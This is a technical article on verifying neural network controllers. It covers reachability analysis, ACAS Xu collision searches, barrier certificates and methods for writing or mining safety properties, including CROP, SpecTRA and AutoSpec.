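Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s towards a wall. Ten times a second, its controller either holds the speed or brakes at 5 m/s². The car needs $v^2/(2 \cdot 5) = 10$ metres to stop. If only 5 metres are left, it hits the wall even if the controller brakes, though braking lowers the impact speed to about 7 m/s. The mistake came five decisions earlier, when the gap was 10 metres and the controller held the speed.

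An engineer might require the controller to brake whenever the gap to a wall is below 5 metres. A controller can satisfy this property in every state and still crash, because 5 metres is enough to stop only from speeds up to about 7 m/s. The cost signal doesn't reveal the mistake either, since it becomes positive only when the vehicle reaches the wall.

What the engineer needs is the set of states from which a failure can no longer be avoided. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, define it under its usual name, the backward reachable tube. A state belongs to it if, for every possible sequence of control inputs, some disturbance (a gust of wind, say) takes the system into failure within the time considered. To compute it, they assign each state a value: the closest the system comes to failure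 if the control does its best and the disturbance its worst. For the car, without disturbances, a gap $g$ and a speed $v$ have the value

$$V(g, v) = g - \frac{v^2}{10},$$

the gap that remains after full braking. At 5 metres and 10 m/s it is −5, so the car is 5 metres short. A collision is unavoidable wherever $V$ is negative (or zero, if touching the wall counts). For most systems there is no such formula, and a program has to solve a differential equation for $V$, usually on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

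This set does not depend on the controller. Any given controller fails from every state in the set, and usually also from other states where a better controller would brake in time.

The robot's bound of 0.05 for the front laser comes from an informal version of the same calculation, based on the distance the robot needs to turn at full speed. The property has to assume this worst case because the robot's seven inputs do not include its speed.

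### Following a box of states through time

The standard way to check a trajectory property is closed-loop reachability analysis. It needs a model of the dynamics, meaning a formula or program that gives the next state for any state and action. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start with a box that contains every permitted starting state.
2. Bound the controller's output over that box.
3. Apply the model to all these states and outputs, and enclose the possible next states in a new box.
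4. Check whether the new box overlaps the unsafe set. If not, return to step 2 with the new box.

If none of the boxes up to step $T$ overlaps the unsafe set, then no trajectory from the starting box reaches that set within $T$ steps. An overlap does not prove that a trajectory is unsafe, because the overlapping part may contain only states the system cannot reach. If the controller chooses among discrete actions, as the robot's does, a box can contain some states where the robot turns left and others where it turns right, so the verifier has to follow both branches.

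The errors grow because each enclosure is the starting point for the next. For example, suppose a robot drives at a wall from 90 to 100 cm away, and its controller covers half the remaining gap every second, so it never reaches the wall. In the first second it moves between 45 and 50 cm. A verifier that bounds the gap and the movement separately computes that the next gap is at least 90 − 50 = 40 cm and at most 100 − 45 = 55 cm.

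| Time | True gap (cm) | Enclosure (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 90 to 100 | 90 to 100 |
| 1 s | 45 to 50 | 40 to 55 |
| 2 s | 22.5 to 25 | 12.5 to 35 |
| 3 s | 11.25 to 12.5 | −5 to 28.75 |

After three seconds the enclosure includes a collision, but the robot could collide only if it were close to the wall and moved as if it were far away. Splitting the starting interval helps, but the enclosure widens by half each second while the true gap halves, so each additional step triples the number of pieces the verifier needs. Ten steps require over 3,000 pieces, and twenty require nearly 200 million. If the verifier instead substitutes the controller's formula into the dynamics, the next gap is $g - g/2 = g/2$ and the enclosure is exact.

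Boxes cause a further error when a set of states rotates. Suppose a small obstacle lies somewhere within a 10 by 10 cm square, and the robot turns on the spot by 45 degrees. Relative to the robot, the square has rotated, and the smallest upright box around it is 14 cm wide. The next turn rotates this larger box, which then needs a still larger box around it. After eight turns, the robot faces its original direction and the true square is back where it was, but the box is 160 cm wide.

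*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) addresses the first of these problems with an algorithm, CLIPPER. It treats all the time steps as one large network in which controller and dynamics alternate, and carries linear bounds through the entire network so that later steps stay linked to the starting state. If the bounds are inconclusive, it splits either a unit of the controller or the range of a state variable, including at intermediate steps. With the same number of pieces, splitting at intermediate steps made the volume of the final enclosure 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting box.

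They tested it on 12 problems from ARCH-COMP 2025, a competition for closed-loop verification. For four of these the required property is false, and CLIPPER only computed the enclosures. These are the other eight, with CORA, the strongest of the older tools, for comparison:

| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
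| Oscillator (TORA 1) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | no result |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no result | no result |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | no result | no result |

CLIPPER proved six of the eight problems, and no other tool in the comparison proved the remaining two. Solvers in CLIPPER's family have improved quickly. Two earlier ones took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds on the unicycle problem. CORA is faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and navigation problems, probably because it encloses states in shapes that can rotate with them, whereas CLIPPER uses boxes aligned with the axes.

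These proofs still cover small systems over short periods. A controller that makes ten decisions a second takes 50 steps in five seconds. The proofs also apply to a discrete-time model of each system, which only approximates its continuous motion.

### Collisions with ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance controller, shows how much single-decision checks can miss. Researchers had proved many single-decision properties of its networks. One hand-written property requires a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, later examined whether the aircraft actually avoid each other.

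The setup makes the task as easy as possible for the controller. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory instantly, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. A collision means the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude.

Their method works backwards from the collisions. It rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they enter the network, so that the network has only finitely many possible inputs. It then divides all collision states into 1.27 million sets and computes, for each one, where the aircraft could have been a second earlier. It runs the network on the rounded versions of these earlier states to check which ones would have led it to give the advisory that results in the collision. It repeats this until no earlier states remain or it reaches a state where the aircraft are still outside the system's range of about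 60,760 feet (18.5 km).

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. The original networks also led to collisions from the same starting states, so rounding was not the cause. In one case, the controller orders a turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but the slow aircraft still ends up in the intruder's path. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's line of flight when the controller turns it back. In a third, 159-second encounter, the advisory switches from a weak left to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, which Bak and Tran consider a likely cause.

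The first case is the most instructive because it would satisfy a property that requires a turn, yet it still ends in a collision. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range or an explicit "do not turn" advisory might have prevented the collision.

Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Simulations of 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude produced 17 collisions on average, typically with the controlled aircraft flying at about 130 feet per second and the intruder at about 1,000. When the altitudes differed at first, the average was 0.07 collisions, or about one in 21 million encounters. The controlled aircraft flew at no more than 452 feet per second in all the simulated collisions at equal altitude, but the backward search found a collision in which it flew at 882.

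When Bak and Tran restricted the controlled aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved in 32 minutes that it never collides. The proof holds for the controller with rounded inputs, so it applies to a real system only if that system rounds its inputs the same way. The networks are also an early prototype, so the collisions are weak evidence about later versions of ACAS Xu.

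### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate can guarantee safety over any number of steps without following states through time. It is a function $h$ that is zero or positive in a chosen set of safe states and negative outside it. If the controller never takes the system from a state with $h \ge 0$ to one with $h < 0$, a trajectory that starts in the set stays there forever. For continuous motion, Li and colleagues give the condition

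$$\nabla h(x) \cdot f(x, \pi(x)) \ge -\alpha\, h(x) \quad \text{wherever } h(x) \ge 0 .$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the controller's action, $f$ gives the state's rate of change, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The left-hand side is the rate at which $h$ changes. It may be negative while $h$ is large, but the permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero as $h$ approaches zero.

For the car, a suitable certificate is the gap that would remain after full braking, $h = g - v^2/10$. With acceleration $a$, $h$ changes at the rate $-v(1 + a/5)$. Under full braking, $a = -5$ and $h$ stays constant, so the condition always holds. If the controller holds the speed, $h$ falls at rate $v$, which satisfies the condition only if $v \le \alpha h$. With $\alpha = 10$ and a speed of 10 m/s, $h$ must be at least 1 metre, so the gap must be at least 11 metres. The certificate turns a trajectory property into a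 condition on single decisions, which a verifier such as α,β-CROWN can check over a whole box of gaps and speeds.

This method requires a model of the dynamics and a suitable $h$. The car's certificate assumes that the brakes deliver 5 m/s². If a wet road reduces this to 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 m/s, and the proof no longer applies. An engineer can guard against this by basing the proof on the weakest braking expected. The problem is harder for the laser robot, because its next readings depend on where all the walls are, and a reading can jump when a beam passes the edge of an obstacle.

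When nobody can write down $h$ or $f$, a neural network can learn them, but the learned functions must then be verified too. Marzari and colleagues conclude in their survey that certificates shift the burden of verification rather than remove it. A related VNN-COMP benchmark, described by Kaulen and colleagues, uses a small network trained to imitate a quadrotor's motion. A proof about that system would apply to a real aircraft only if the imitation's errors were also bounded.

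Barrier certificates also do not show that the system will reach its target. Control engineers show this with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must fall at every step until the system reaches the target.

### Memory and several controllers

Some controllers are recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier inputs. Such a controller can choose different actions in the same state, depending on how it got there, so even a check of one decision has to account for earlier inputs. Requiring the decision to be safe for every conceivable memory is too strict, because many combinations of memory values never arise.

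Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, record the memories that occur during training and train a classifier to recognise which ones are possible in a given state. Their method, RNN-ProVe, draws random memories, discards those the classifier rejects and counts violations among the rest. On a navigation task in a 4 × 4 grid, unfiltered sampling gave a violation rate of 23.87%, while an exact calculation over the possible memories gave 1.44% and RNN-ProVe gave 1.42%. The exact calculation took 223 seconds. RNN-ProVe took less than a tenth of a second once its classifier was trained.

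On a 16 × 16 grid, the exact method timed out after 45 minutes, and RNN-ProVe estimated a rate of 0.79%, with a stated error of up to 2.61 percentage points at 99% confidence. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about four times the estimate. The error bound depends on the classifier being as accurate on randomly drawn memories as on its test data.

For teams of controllers, Marzari and Marchesini check each one separately and report the highest violation rate. In a task where two agents push a box together, that rate was 1.18% on a 10 × 10 grid and 1.73% on a 20 × 20 grid. Checking agents separately keeps the work manageable, but it cannot detect failures that arise only when the agents act together. For example, if two of the cars drive towards each other at 10 m/s, they need 20 metres between them to stop. They will therefore collide if they follow a rule to brake at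 11 metres, even though that rule keeps either car from hitting a wall.

### How single decisions can add up

Single-decision properties have a strong practical advantage because they need no model of the environment. Standard verifiers can check them directly, and Marzari and colleagues describe these tools in their survey as the most mature in the field. A closed-loop proof may not be available for a robot that has to work in unmapped buildings.

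Single-decision properties can even guarantee a safe trajectory if the engineer chooses the preconditions with the dynamics in mind. The car may hold its speed for another tenth of a second only if the gap is at least $v^2/10 + 0.1v$. This boundary is curved, but a few boxes can cover the region below it. In each of the following boxes, the property forbids holding the speed:

| Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) |
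|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | below 0.6 |
| 2 to 4 | below 2.0 |
| 4 to 6 | below 4.2 |
| 6 to 8 | below 7.2 |
| 8 to 10 | below 11.0 |

A car that starts at no more than 10 m/s with enough room to stop never hits the wall if its controller satisfies all five properties. Outside the boxes, the car can hold its speed for one more step and still stop in time. Inside them, it brakes, which leaves $h$ unchanged. The verifier can check the five properties without a model because the engineer has already used one to choose the numbers.

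The boxes make the car more cautious than necessary. Just above 8 m/s it has to brake at 11 metres, although about 7.3 metres would be enough. Narrower speed ranges reduce this excess caution but require more properties, and with more than two inputs the number of boxes rises quickly.

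## Properties written by hand and properties mined from data

The five boxes for the car came from a formula for its stopping distance. Engineers have written most properties for neural networks similarly, from what they know about the machine and its task. Several newer methods instead derive properties from data, older software or neural networks. These methods can also be used for tasks where nobody can write down a formula, but the properties they produce may be wrong.

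### From a hazard to a box

An engineer starts with a hazard, such as the robot driving into something in front of it, and then looks for the inputs that reveal it. In this example, the relevant input is the front laser, and perhaps the lasers next to it. The distance and heading of the goal carry no information about obstacles, so the engineer leaves them at their full range.

The interval for the front laser follows from speed and stopping distance. Suppose the robot drives at 0.2 m/s, makes five decisions a second, and has to brake at 0.5 m/s² before it can turn on the spot. The engineer adds up four distances:

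- 0.04 m that the robot covers before its next decision
- 0.04 m of braking distance, from $v^2/2a = 0.2^2/(2 \cdot 0.5)$
- 0.07 m between the laser and the robot's front edge
- 0.02 m for measurement error

The total is 0.17 m. If the laser has a range of 3.5 m, that is 0.049 on the normalised scale. The engineer rounds this up to 0.05, which is the bound that Marchesini and colleagues measured.

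The last step is to name the forbidden action, here "forward". The same steps give a property that forbids turning left when there is an obstacle on the left, and another that does the same for the right. But in a dead end, all three properties apply at once and forbid every action the five-laser robot has. The engineer then has to narrow the preconditions, as the five-laser property does by requiring open space on both sides, or give the robot another action, such as reversing.

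A new hazard requires new inputs and new properties. Marzari and colleagues added moving obstacles, which can hit the robot from behind, so they gave the robot 21 lasers covering the full circle around it and wrote additional properties for its back.

### Aircraft, video streams and network traffic

ACAS Xu suits hand-written properties because its five inputs are physical quantities. One property requires a turn in a head-on encounter. It applies when the intruder is close, almost straight ahead and flying in nearly the opposite direction, and it forbids "clear of conflict", the only one of the five advisories that is not a turn.

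Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, found the same advantage in controllers for computer systems. They examined Aurora, which decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet; Pensieve, which chooses the bit rate of the next piece of a video; and a scheduler for computing jobs. These networks read a few quantities selected by experts, such as recent delays, so an engineer can reason about the right decision, which is much harder to do with the pixels of a camera image.

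One of their requirements for Pensieve is that it should eventually stop choosing the lowest bit rate if the video downloads faster than it plays. Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, turn this into a property of single decisions. Each piece of video lasts 4 seconds. If the last few pieces each took less than 4 seconds to download and the buffer holds more than 4 seconds of video, Pensieve must not choose the lowest bit rate. The 4 has the same role as the robot's 0.05, and the engineer can justify it the same way.

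The original requirements of Eliyahu and colleagues concern sequences of decisions. For example, Aurora must not keep its sending rate too low for too long when network conditions are excellent. To check $t$ decisions in a row, their tool whiRL links $t$ copies of the neural network, which raises the worst-case work from $2^n$ to $2^{tn}$ for a neural network with $n$ units. Some requirements held and others failed. In one failure, Aurora kept lowering its rate until it reached the minimum, although conditions were excellent.

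Both groups of properties now serve mainly as test problems for verifiers. VNN-COMP still times its entrants on the ACAS Xu properties, and it has also included properties for Pensieve and Aurora. Chaudhary and colleagues compared the 2023 Pensieve and Aurora properties with states they had recorded from conventional algorithms for the same two tasks. None of the recorded states satisfied any of the preconditions. Checking such properties provides good evidence of a verifier's speed but little evidence of how the controller behaves in use.

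### What hand-written sets leave out

Writing a property by hand requires detailed knowledge of the robot's size, its speeds and the obstacles it will meet. Marzari and colleagues think this may be infeasible for robots with complex dynamics, such as four-legged robots with many joints. Marchesini and colleagues wrote no properties by hand for a simulated drone and relied on properties built from the drone's failures.

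Joints cause trouble partly because the dangerous region has a shape that boxes cover poorly. Suppose a legged robot falls over when the sum of its joint angles exceeds a limit. With two joints, the dangerous combinations form a triangle in one corner of the input space, and the largest box inside it covers half its area. With $n$ joints, the largest box covers $n!/n^n$ of the region, which for twelve joints is about one part in 19,000. A larger box would also forbid actions in safe states.

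Even for wheeled robots, the usual three to five properties leave gaps. Marchesini and colleagues tested a set of three. Whenever their robot entered an unsafe state during training, they counted how many of the three preconditions contained that state. The average was below one, so some unsafe states lay outside all three. The share of uncovered states can be larger than the average suggests, because a robot in a corner may be in two preconditions at once. For example, if 20% of the unsafe states are in two preconditions and 40% are in one, the average is 0.8, but 40% are in none.

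This may be partly because the property for "forward" restricts only the front laser. Its input box therefore leaves out cases where the robot clips the corner of a wall one beam further to the side.

The hand-written rules for network controllers also cover few states. When Chaudhary and colleagues converted the 2021 study's rules into properties of single decisions, at most 9% of the states they had recorded from conventional algorithms fell under any of the properties. This is weaker evidence than the robot measurement, because a safety property is meant for unusual situations and need not apply to ordinary ones. The relevant measure is the share of unsafe states it covers.

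Hand-written properties have the advantage that they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way as the controller. If an engineer misjudges a braking distance, for example, the mistake has nothing to do with how the network was trained. But the property and the controller can both fail because of a fault in the inputs they share. If the robot's beams are 30 degrees apart, the gap between them is 9 cm at a distance of 0.17 m, and a table leg fits in it. The controller cannot detect the leg, and no property defined over its inputs can forbid driving into it.

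### Rules from older algorithms

Many neural controllers replace a conventional program that did the same job. SpecTRA, the method of Chaudhary and colleagues, derives properties from such programs. For Pensieve they used two, one that chooses the bit rate from the amount of video in the buffer and one that plans ahead with a model of the stream. The method works as follows:

1. Record the decisions of both programs and divide the input space into a grid of equal cells.
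2. Keep the cells with enough recordings of each program, and list all the actions that either of them chose there.
3. Discard any cell where the two programs together chose every possible action, because it rules nothing out.
4. Group nearby cells with similar lists, draw the smallest box around each group, and forbid the actions that neither program chose in the group.

Mining took less than 30 seconds and gave 30 properties for Pensieve. One of them forbids the lowest bit rate when the buffer holds about 11 to 12 seconds of video, even if the last download took up to 7.9 seconds. The hand-written rule applies only if downloads take less than 4 seconds, so it does not cover the slower downloads.

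The verifier α,β-CROWN then checked three versions of Pensieve. For the smallest, it proved 5 of the 30 properties, found counterexamples to 20 and ran out of time on 5. For the largest, it proved 1 and refuted 28. A separate search for violations found a case where the largest version chose the highest bit rate even though the buffer held only one piece of video and the last download had been slow, which may well interrupt the video. The buffer-based program chooses the lowest bit rate in the same situation.

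Not every counterexample is a fault in Pensieve, though. On new recordings, the buffer-based program satisfied the properties every time they applied, but the planning program did so only 87% of the time. The smallest box around a group of cells can also contain cells outside the group, and the properties then forbid actions that one of the programs they were mined from would choose. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore describe their properties as "guidance rather than strict requirements".

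The only property the method produced for Aurora requires the sending rate to change, in either direction. Because Aurora's output varies continuously, if it raises the rate in one part of the box and lowers it in another, there must be states in between where it leaves the rate unchanged, and each of them is a counterexample. Aurora could satisfy the property only by raising the rate throughout the box or lowering it throughout the box. The verifier reached no result within ten minutes.

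SpecTRA's properties come from programs that people wrote, so they do not inherit bad behaviour that a network learns from its reward. But the recordings for Pensieve came from its training environment, so neither the network's training nor the properties cover situations missing from that environment. And if both programs avoid an action that would be better, the resulting property forbids it. Chaudhary and colleagues defend the choice of these programs on the grounds that they have worked well over years of use, and that using two reduces the influence of either one's weaknesses. They did not use more than two because each additional program reduces the number of cells in which the properties rule out at least one action.

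### Boxes from labelled data

*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) needs no older program and instead trains a decision tree on a dataset that pairs every input with the correct output. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of tests such as whether $x_2$ is below 0.05, so the inputs that follow the same path through the tree form a box. Each box becomes a precondition, and the outputs of the data inside it determine the postcondition.

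A comparison of the method with people used a network that predicts the data rate of a mobile connection from its last four values. The hand-written rules assume that a steady rise or fall continues and that a stable rate stays stable.

| Source of the properties | Share of data covered | Correct where they apply | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.5% | 89.6% | 54.2% |
| Regular grid | 99.6% | 77.6% | 87.2% |
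| Clustering | 99.9% | 69.6% | 82.1% |
| AutoSpec | 99.98% | 71.9% | 83.6% |

Properties written by hand have the lowest F1 score, which combines accuracy and coverage. Accuracy matters more for a safety property than the F1 score suggests. AutoSpec's properties are wrong for 28% of the data they apply to, so an engineer who trained a controller on them would penalise many correct decisions. A regular grid also performs better than AutoSpec here. AutoSpec's tree has a clear advantage when there are more inputs. For a network that detects cyberattacks from 78 inputs, the grid method did not finish within six hours, whereas AutoSpec's properties were correct for 99.96% of the data. In a mobile radio task with 4,096 inputs, AutoSpec's accuracy fell to 43%.

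Jin and colleagues also certify a minimum accuracy for each property with Hoeffding's inequality, the same bound used for the sampled violation rates. With 50,000 data points, the true accuracy is at most 0.55 percentage points below the measured one, with 95% confidence. But they divide the number of errors by the size of the whole dataset, not by the number of points in the box. If a box contains 50 of the 50,000 points and the property is wrong for all 50, its measured accuracy is still 99.9%, and the certificate guarantees at least 99.35%. This explains how all of AutoSpec's certificates for the radio task could hold up on new data although the properties were wrong more often than right. The inequality also requires a property chosen beforehand, but the certificates use the same data that produced the boxes.

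Mislabelled data is the most obvious reason an AutoSpec property and a network might share an error. Jin and colleagues trained the data-rate network they checked on the same dataset from which they derived the properties, so any labelling mistake would affect both. The check can still expose errors that arise in training, because a tree and a network generalise differently. It found a case in which the network predicted a sharp fall after the data rate had risen steadily.

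A robot controller's dataset would also have to contain the correct action for each state. A skilled driver could supply these actions, but the properties would then include the driver's habits. All four datasets in the evaluation concern prediction or classification, so how well the method works for controllers remains open.

### Patterns inside the network

Input ranges are of little use for camera images, since the brightness of a single pixel reveals almost nothing about the scene. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, argue that defining the right region of images by hand is no easier than programming a solution to the task. They instead describe regions by the activity of the network's hidden units. To get the pattern for the digit 1, they run a trained classifier on all training images of a 1 and record which units are active for nearly all of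 them and which are inactive for nearly all of them. A verifier then tries to prove that the network classifies every image with this pattern as a 1.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, patterns that passed this check covered up to 84% of the test images. Small neighbourhoods around the training images, the usual way to specify correct behaviour for images, covered none of the test images.

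A stricter pattern matches fewer images of other digits but misses more zeros. If the pattern includes only units that behave the same way for every training image of a zero, it matches 967 of the 980 zeros in the test set and 20 images of other digits. If it also includes units that behave the same way for 99% of those training images, it matches 775 zeros and one image of another digit.

In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) remove the units that the proof does not need from a pattern, so that the pattern covers more inputs. They illustrate this on ACAS Xu with the region of states in which a weak left turn is the correct advisory. Neighbourhoods around three sample states cover about 4% of this region, a pattern learned from the whole region covers 26%, and the reduced pattern covers 32%.

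Activation patterns are the most likely of these methods to repeat the controller's own mistakes. Suppose a thin pole produces the same pattern in the robot's network as open floor. If the verifier proves that this pattern always leads to "forward", the verified property includes the mistake.

Something similar happened on MNIST, where one test image has the label 7 but matches the verified pattern for 1. Geng and colleagues reply that the data can be imperfect too. That may be true of this image, but the method cannot show whether the label or the network is wrong. Their argument that people cannot define the region by hand is convincing for images, but not for a robot with five lasers. Each pattern is also specific to one network, so an engineer cannot use it to compare two controllers and has to derive it again after retraining.

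### A second network as a definition

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, deal with images by training a separate network to recognise the concept that the property needs. Their example is a car that must slow down at stop signs. If $f$ is the controller and $g$ the network that recognises stop signs, the property for a camera image $x$ is

$$g(x) = \text{yes} \implies f(x) = \text{decelerate}.$$

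They call $g$ a specification network. The verifier feeds the same image into both networks and searches for an image where $g$ outputs "yes" and $f$ does not slow down. This works with existing verifiers, though the two networks together are larger than the controller alone. A prototype based on the verifier Marabou checked various such properties for networks trained on German traffic signs and on MNIST, and returned informative counterexamples for some of the properties that failed.

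The property requires nothing of the controller when $g$ misses a stop sign. Suppose $g$ misses 1% of all stop signs. If its errors are independent of the controller's, $g$ still recognises 99% of the signs that the controller ignores. If both networks fail on the same signs, such as those half covered by snow, $g$ recognises none of them. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training $g$ on different data and preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators could supply specification networks, so that developers do not control them. These measures make shared errors less likely, but if both datasets were collected on dry summer days, neither would contain snow-covered signs.

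False alarms occur when $g$ wrongly detects a stop sign. A verifier considers every possible image, including meaningless ones that $g$ misclassifies as stop signs, and reports a violation when the controller correctly ignores them. To exclude these images, Xie and colleagues propose adding to the precondition another network that recognises realistic images, but the engineer then depends on that network being correct as well.

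### Requirements from hazard analysis and plain language

Safety engineers had systematic methods for finding hazards long before neural networks. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes several projects that apply such methods to robots. In one, engineers derived safety requirements for a drone that inspects mines and has to find its own way back if it loses its signal. They listed hazards ranging from flying too close to a wall to causing an explosion, and assessed the risks. They also did a dependent failure analysis, which looks for single causes that could disable several parts of a system at once. The same analysis would be useful for a neural network controller and its properties, since it would identify the laser beams and training data that the controller and its properties share.

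In another project, engineers wrote 20 requirements for a robotic arm that grasps debris in space. They used FRET, a tool that accepts restricted English in which each sentence has a precise meaning, including when something has to happen. For the laser robot, such a requirement might read "if the front distance is below 0.17 m, the controller shall immediately not choose forward". The condition corresponds to the precondition and the rest to the postcondition, so only the conversion to the normalised scale is missing. The engineer still has to supply the 0.17 m threshold.

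The debris project also showed why such numbers need testing on hardware. Some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation did not match the limitations of the physical arm.

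## Generating properties from failures

When a robot hits something in training, a program can use the sensor readings and the action that led to the collision to generate a property. It doesn't need an engineer's formula, an older program or labelled data. CROP (Collection and Refinement of Online Properties) works this way. Marzari and colleagues introduced it in the 2023 paper that the five-laser robot comes from. "Online" means that CROP builds the properties while the controller is still learning.

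### From a collision to a box

CROP checks the cost signal after every action. If the signal is positive at step $t$, the robot has just collided, and CROP does the following:

1. It takes the previous state $s_{t-1}$ and the action $a_{t-1}$ that the controller chose there.
2. It replaces every input $x_i$ of that state with the interval $[x_i - \varepsilon,\ x_i]$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small fixed number.
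3. It forbids $a_{t-1}$ in the resulting box.

CROP uses $s_{t-1}$ because the controller made its choice there. At $s_t$ the robot has already touched the obstacle.

Suppose the five-laser robot is in the state $s' = (0.96,\ 0.07,\ 0.04,\ 0.05,\ 0.99,\ 0.4,\ 0)$ from the first section, drives forward and hits the wall. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, CROP forbids "forward" in a box that resembles the hand-written one:

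| Input | Reading | Generated interval | Hand-written interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0$ (outermost laser) | 0.96 | [0.91, 0.96] | [0.95, 1] |
| $x_1$ | 0.07 | [0.02, 0.07] | [0.03, 0.08] |
| $x_2$ (front laser) | 0.04 | [0, 0.04] | [0, 0.05] |
| $x_3$ | 0.05 | [0, 0.05] | [0.03, 0.08] |
| $x_4$ (outermost laser) | 0.99 | [0.94, 0.99] | [0.95, 1] |
| $x_5$ (goal distance) | 0.4 | [0.35, 0.4] | [−1, 1] |
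| $x_6$ (goal heading) | 0 | [−0.05, 0] | [−1, 1] |

The rule would start the front laser's interval at −0.01, but no laser reports a negative distance, so the interval starts at 0.

Only about 5% of the generated box lies inside the hand-written one. Each generated laser interval shares between 20% and 100% of its length with the corresponding hand-written interval, and the overlap between the boxes is the product of these shares. A property generated from a collision therefore covers new states even where an engineer has already written a property for the same kind of obstacle.

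The generated box has 1/2,000 of the hand-written box's volume, mainly because it covers so few goal positions. CROP cannot detect that the goal's position is irrelevant to whether a move hits a wall, so its box covers only one in 1,600 of the possible combinations of goal distance and heading. Without merging, the robot would have to hit the same wall at least 1,600 times to cover what the engineer covered with one property.

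Because of an error, the published pseudocode never stores any properties. It adds a new property only inside a loop over existing properties that forbid the same action and contain the same state, but the collection starts out empty, so the loop never runs. The program used in the experiments must have worked differently, because it collected many properties.

### The companion paper and the journal article

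Marchesini and colleagues use a simpler version in their companion paper, also from 2023. They start with hand-written properties, and when the robot enters an unsafe state, their program adds one box of fixed size around that state and forbids the action the robot performed. The extra box only ensures that every unsafe state lies in at least one precondition, which the hand-written properties did not guarantee. The program does not accumulate or merge these boxes.

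For the simulated drone, they used only generated boxes, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. A drone's actions are continuous, so a property that forbade one exact action would be almost useless, since the controller could satisfy it by changing the action by a millionth. They therefore also forbade actions that matched the original "up to decimal precision".

Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, penalise a controller for its violation rate and give a probabilistic guarantee for the sampled estimate of that rate. A chapter of Marzari's doctoral thesis *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems* builds on this article and combines CROP with the companion paper's sampling method, keeping CROP's generation step unchanged. In its experiments, CROP's properties led to safer controllers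 than 15 hand-written ones, with or without an extra box per collision.

### Whether the last action was to blame

CROP assumes that the action just before the collision caused it. This is true in a simulator where the robot can change its speed instantly. If the robot has to brake, the mistake may have come earlier.

The robot from the previous section covers 4 cm between two decisions and needs another 4 cm to stop. If it hits a wall before its next decision, the wall was at most 4 cm away when it last chose "forward", and braking then would not have kept it clear. It needed to brake one decision earlier, when the wall was up to 8 cm away.

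The one-sided interval makes this worse. One step earlier, the front laser reading was 4 cm higher, or about 0.011 on the normalised scale. CROP's box extends only towards lower readings, so it excludes the state in which braking would have helped. A box that extended by 0.05 in both directions would normally include it.

CROP can also forbid the right action. If a car brakes too late and hits a wall, CROP forbids braking in the state just before the impact, although braking reduced the damage. Similarly, if a robot stands still and a moving obstacle hits it, CROP forbids standing still, even if every other action would also have ended in a collision.

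After enough collisions from such a state, CROP will have forbidden every action there, and no controller can satisfy all the properties at once. This contradiction suggests that the robot should never have entered the state. A program could then forbid the action that led into it and repeat the process from the previous state, but CROP does not do this.

Another way to find the mistake is to compare many trajectories. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), an evaluator labels whole segments of a trajectory, marking a segment unsafe if it contains even one unsafe step. The training algorithm then treats every step of an unsafe segment as unsafe. Over time, harmless steps receive both labels because they also appear in safe segments, while unsafe steps are only labeled unsafe. The algorithm assigns a cost to any step whose estimated probability of being safe is below one half.

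This method can identify a mistake made well before the collision, but only if the evaluator recognises it. An evaluator who looks only for contact with a wall will label a segment that ends just before the impact as safe. The method also requires many labelled segments, whereas CROP builds a box from a single collision.

### How far the danger extends

In building the box, CROP also assumes that the same action is dangerous in nearby states. For laser readings, this is usually true in the direction CROP chooses. If the robot hits a wall by driving forward when the front laser reads 0.04, it will also hit the wall at 0.03, but at 0.06 it might still have room.

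The better reason for using a one-sided interval is that a lower reading means a closer obstacle. Marzari instead uses it to exclude states that may be infeasible. For example, a two-sided interval around the reading 0.99 would extend to 1.04, beyond the laser's scale. But a one-sided interval can also extend past the lower end of the scale, as the front laser showed, and cutting off the interval at the limits of the scale solves both problems.

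If lower laser readings never make "forward" safe, the box's laser intervals could extend down to 0, which would make the box in the example more than 500 times as large. However, the larger box would include states with obstacles on all sides, where the robot may have no safe action left.

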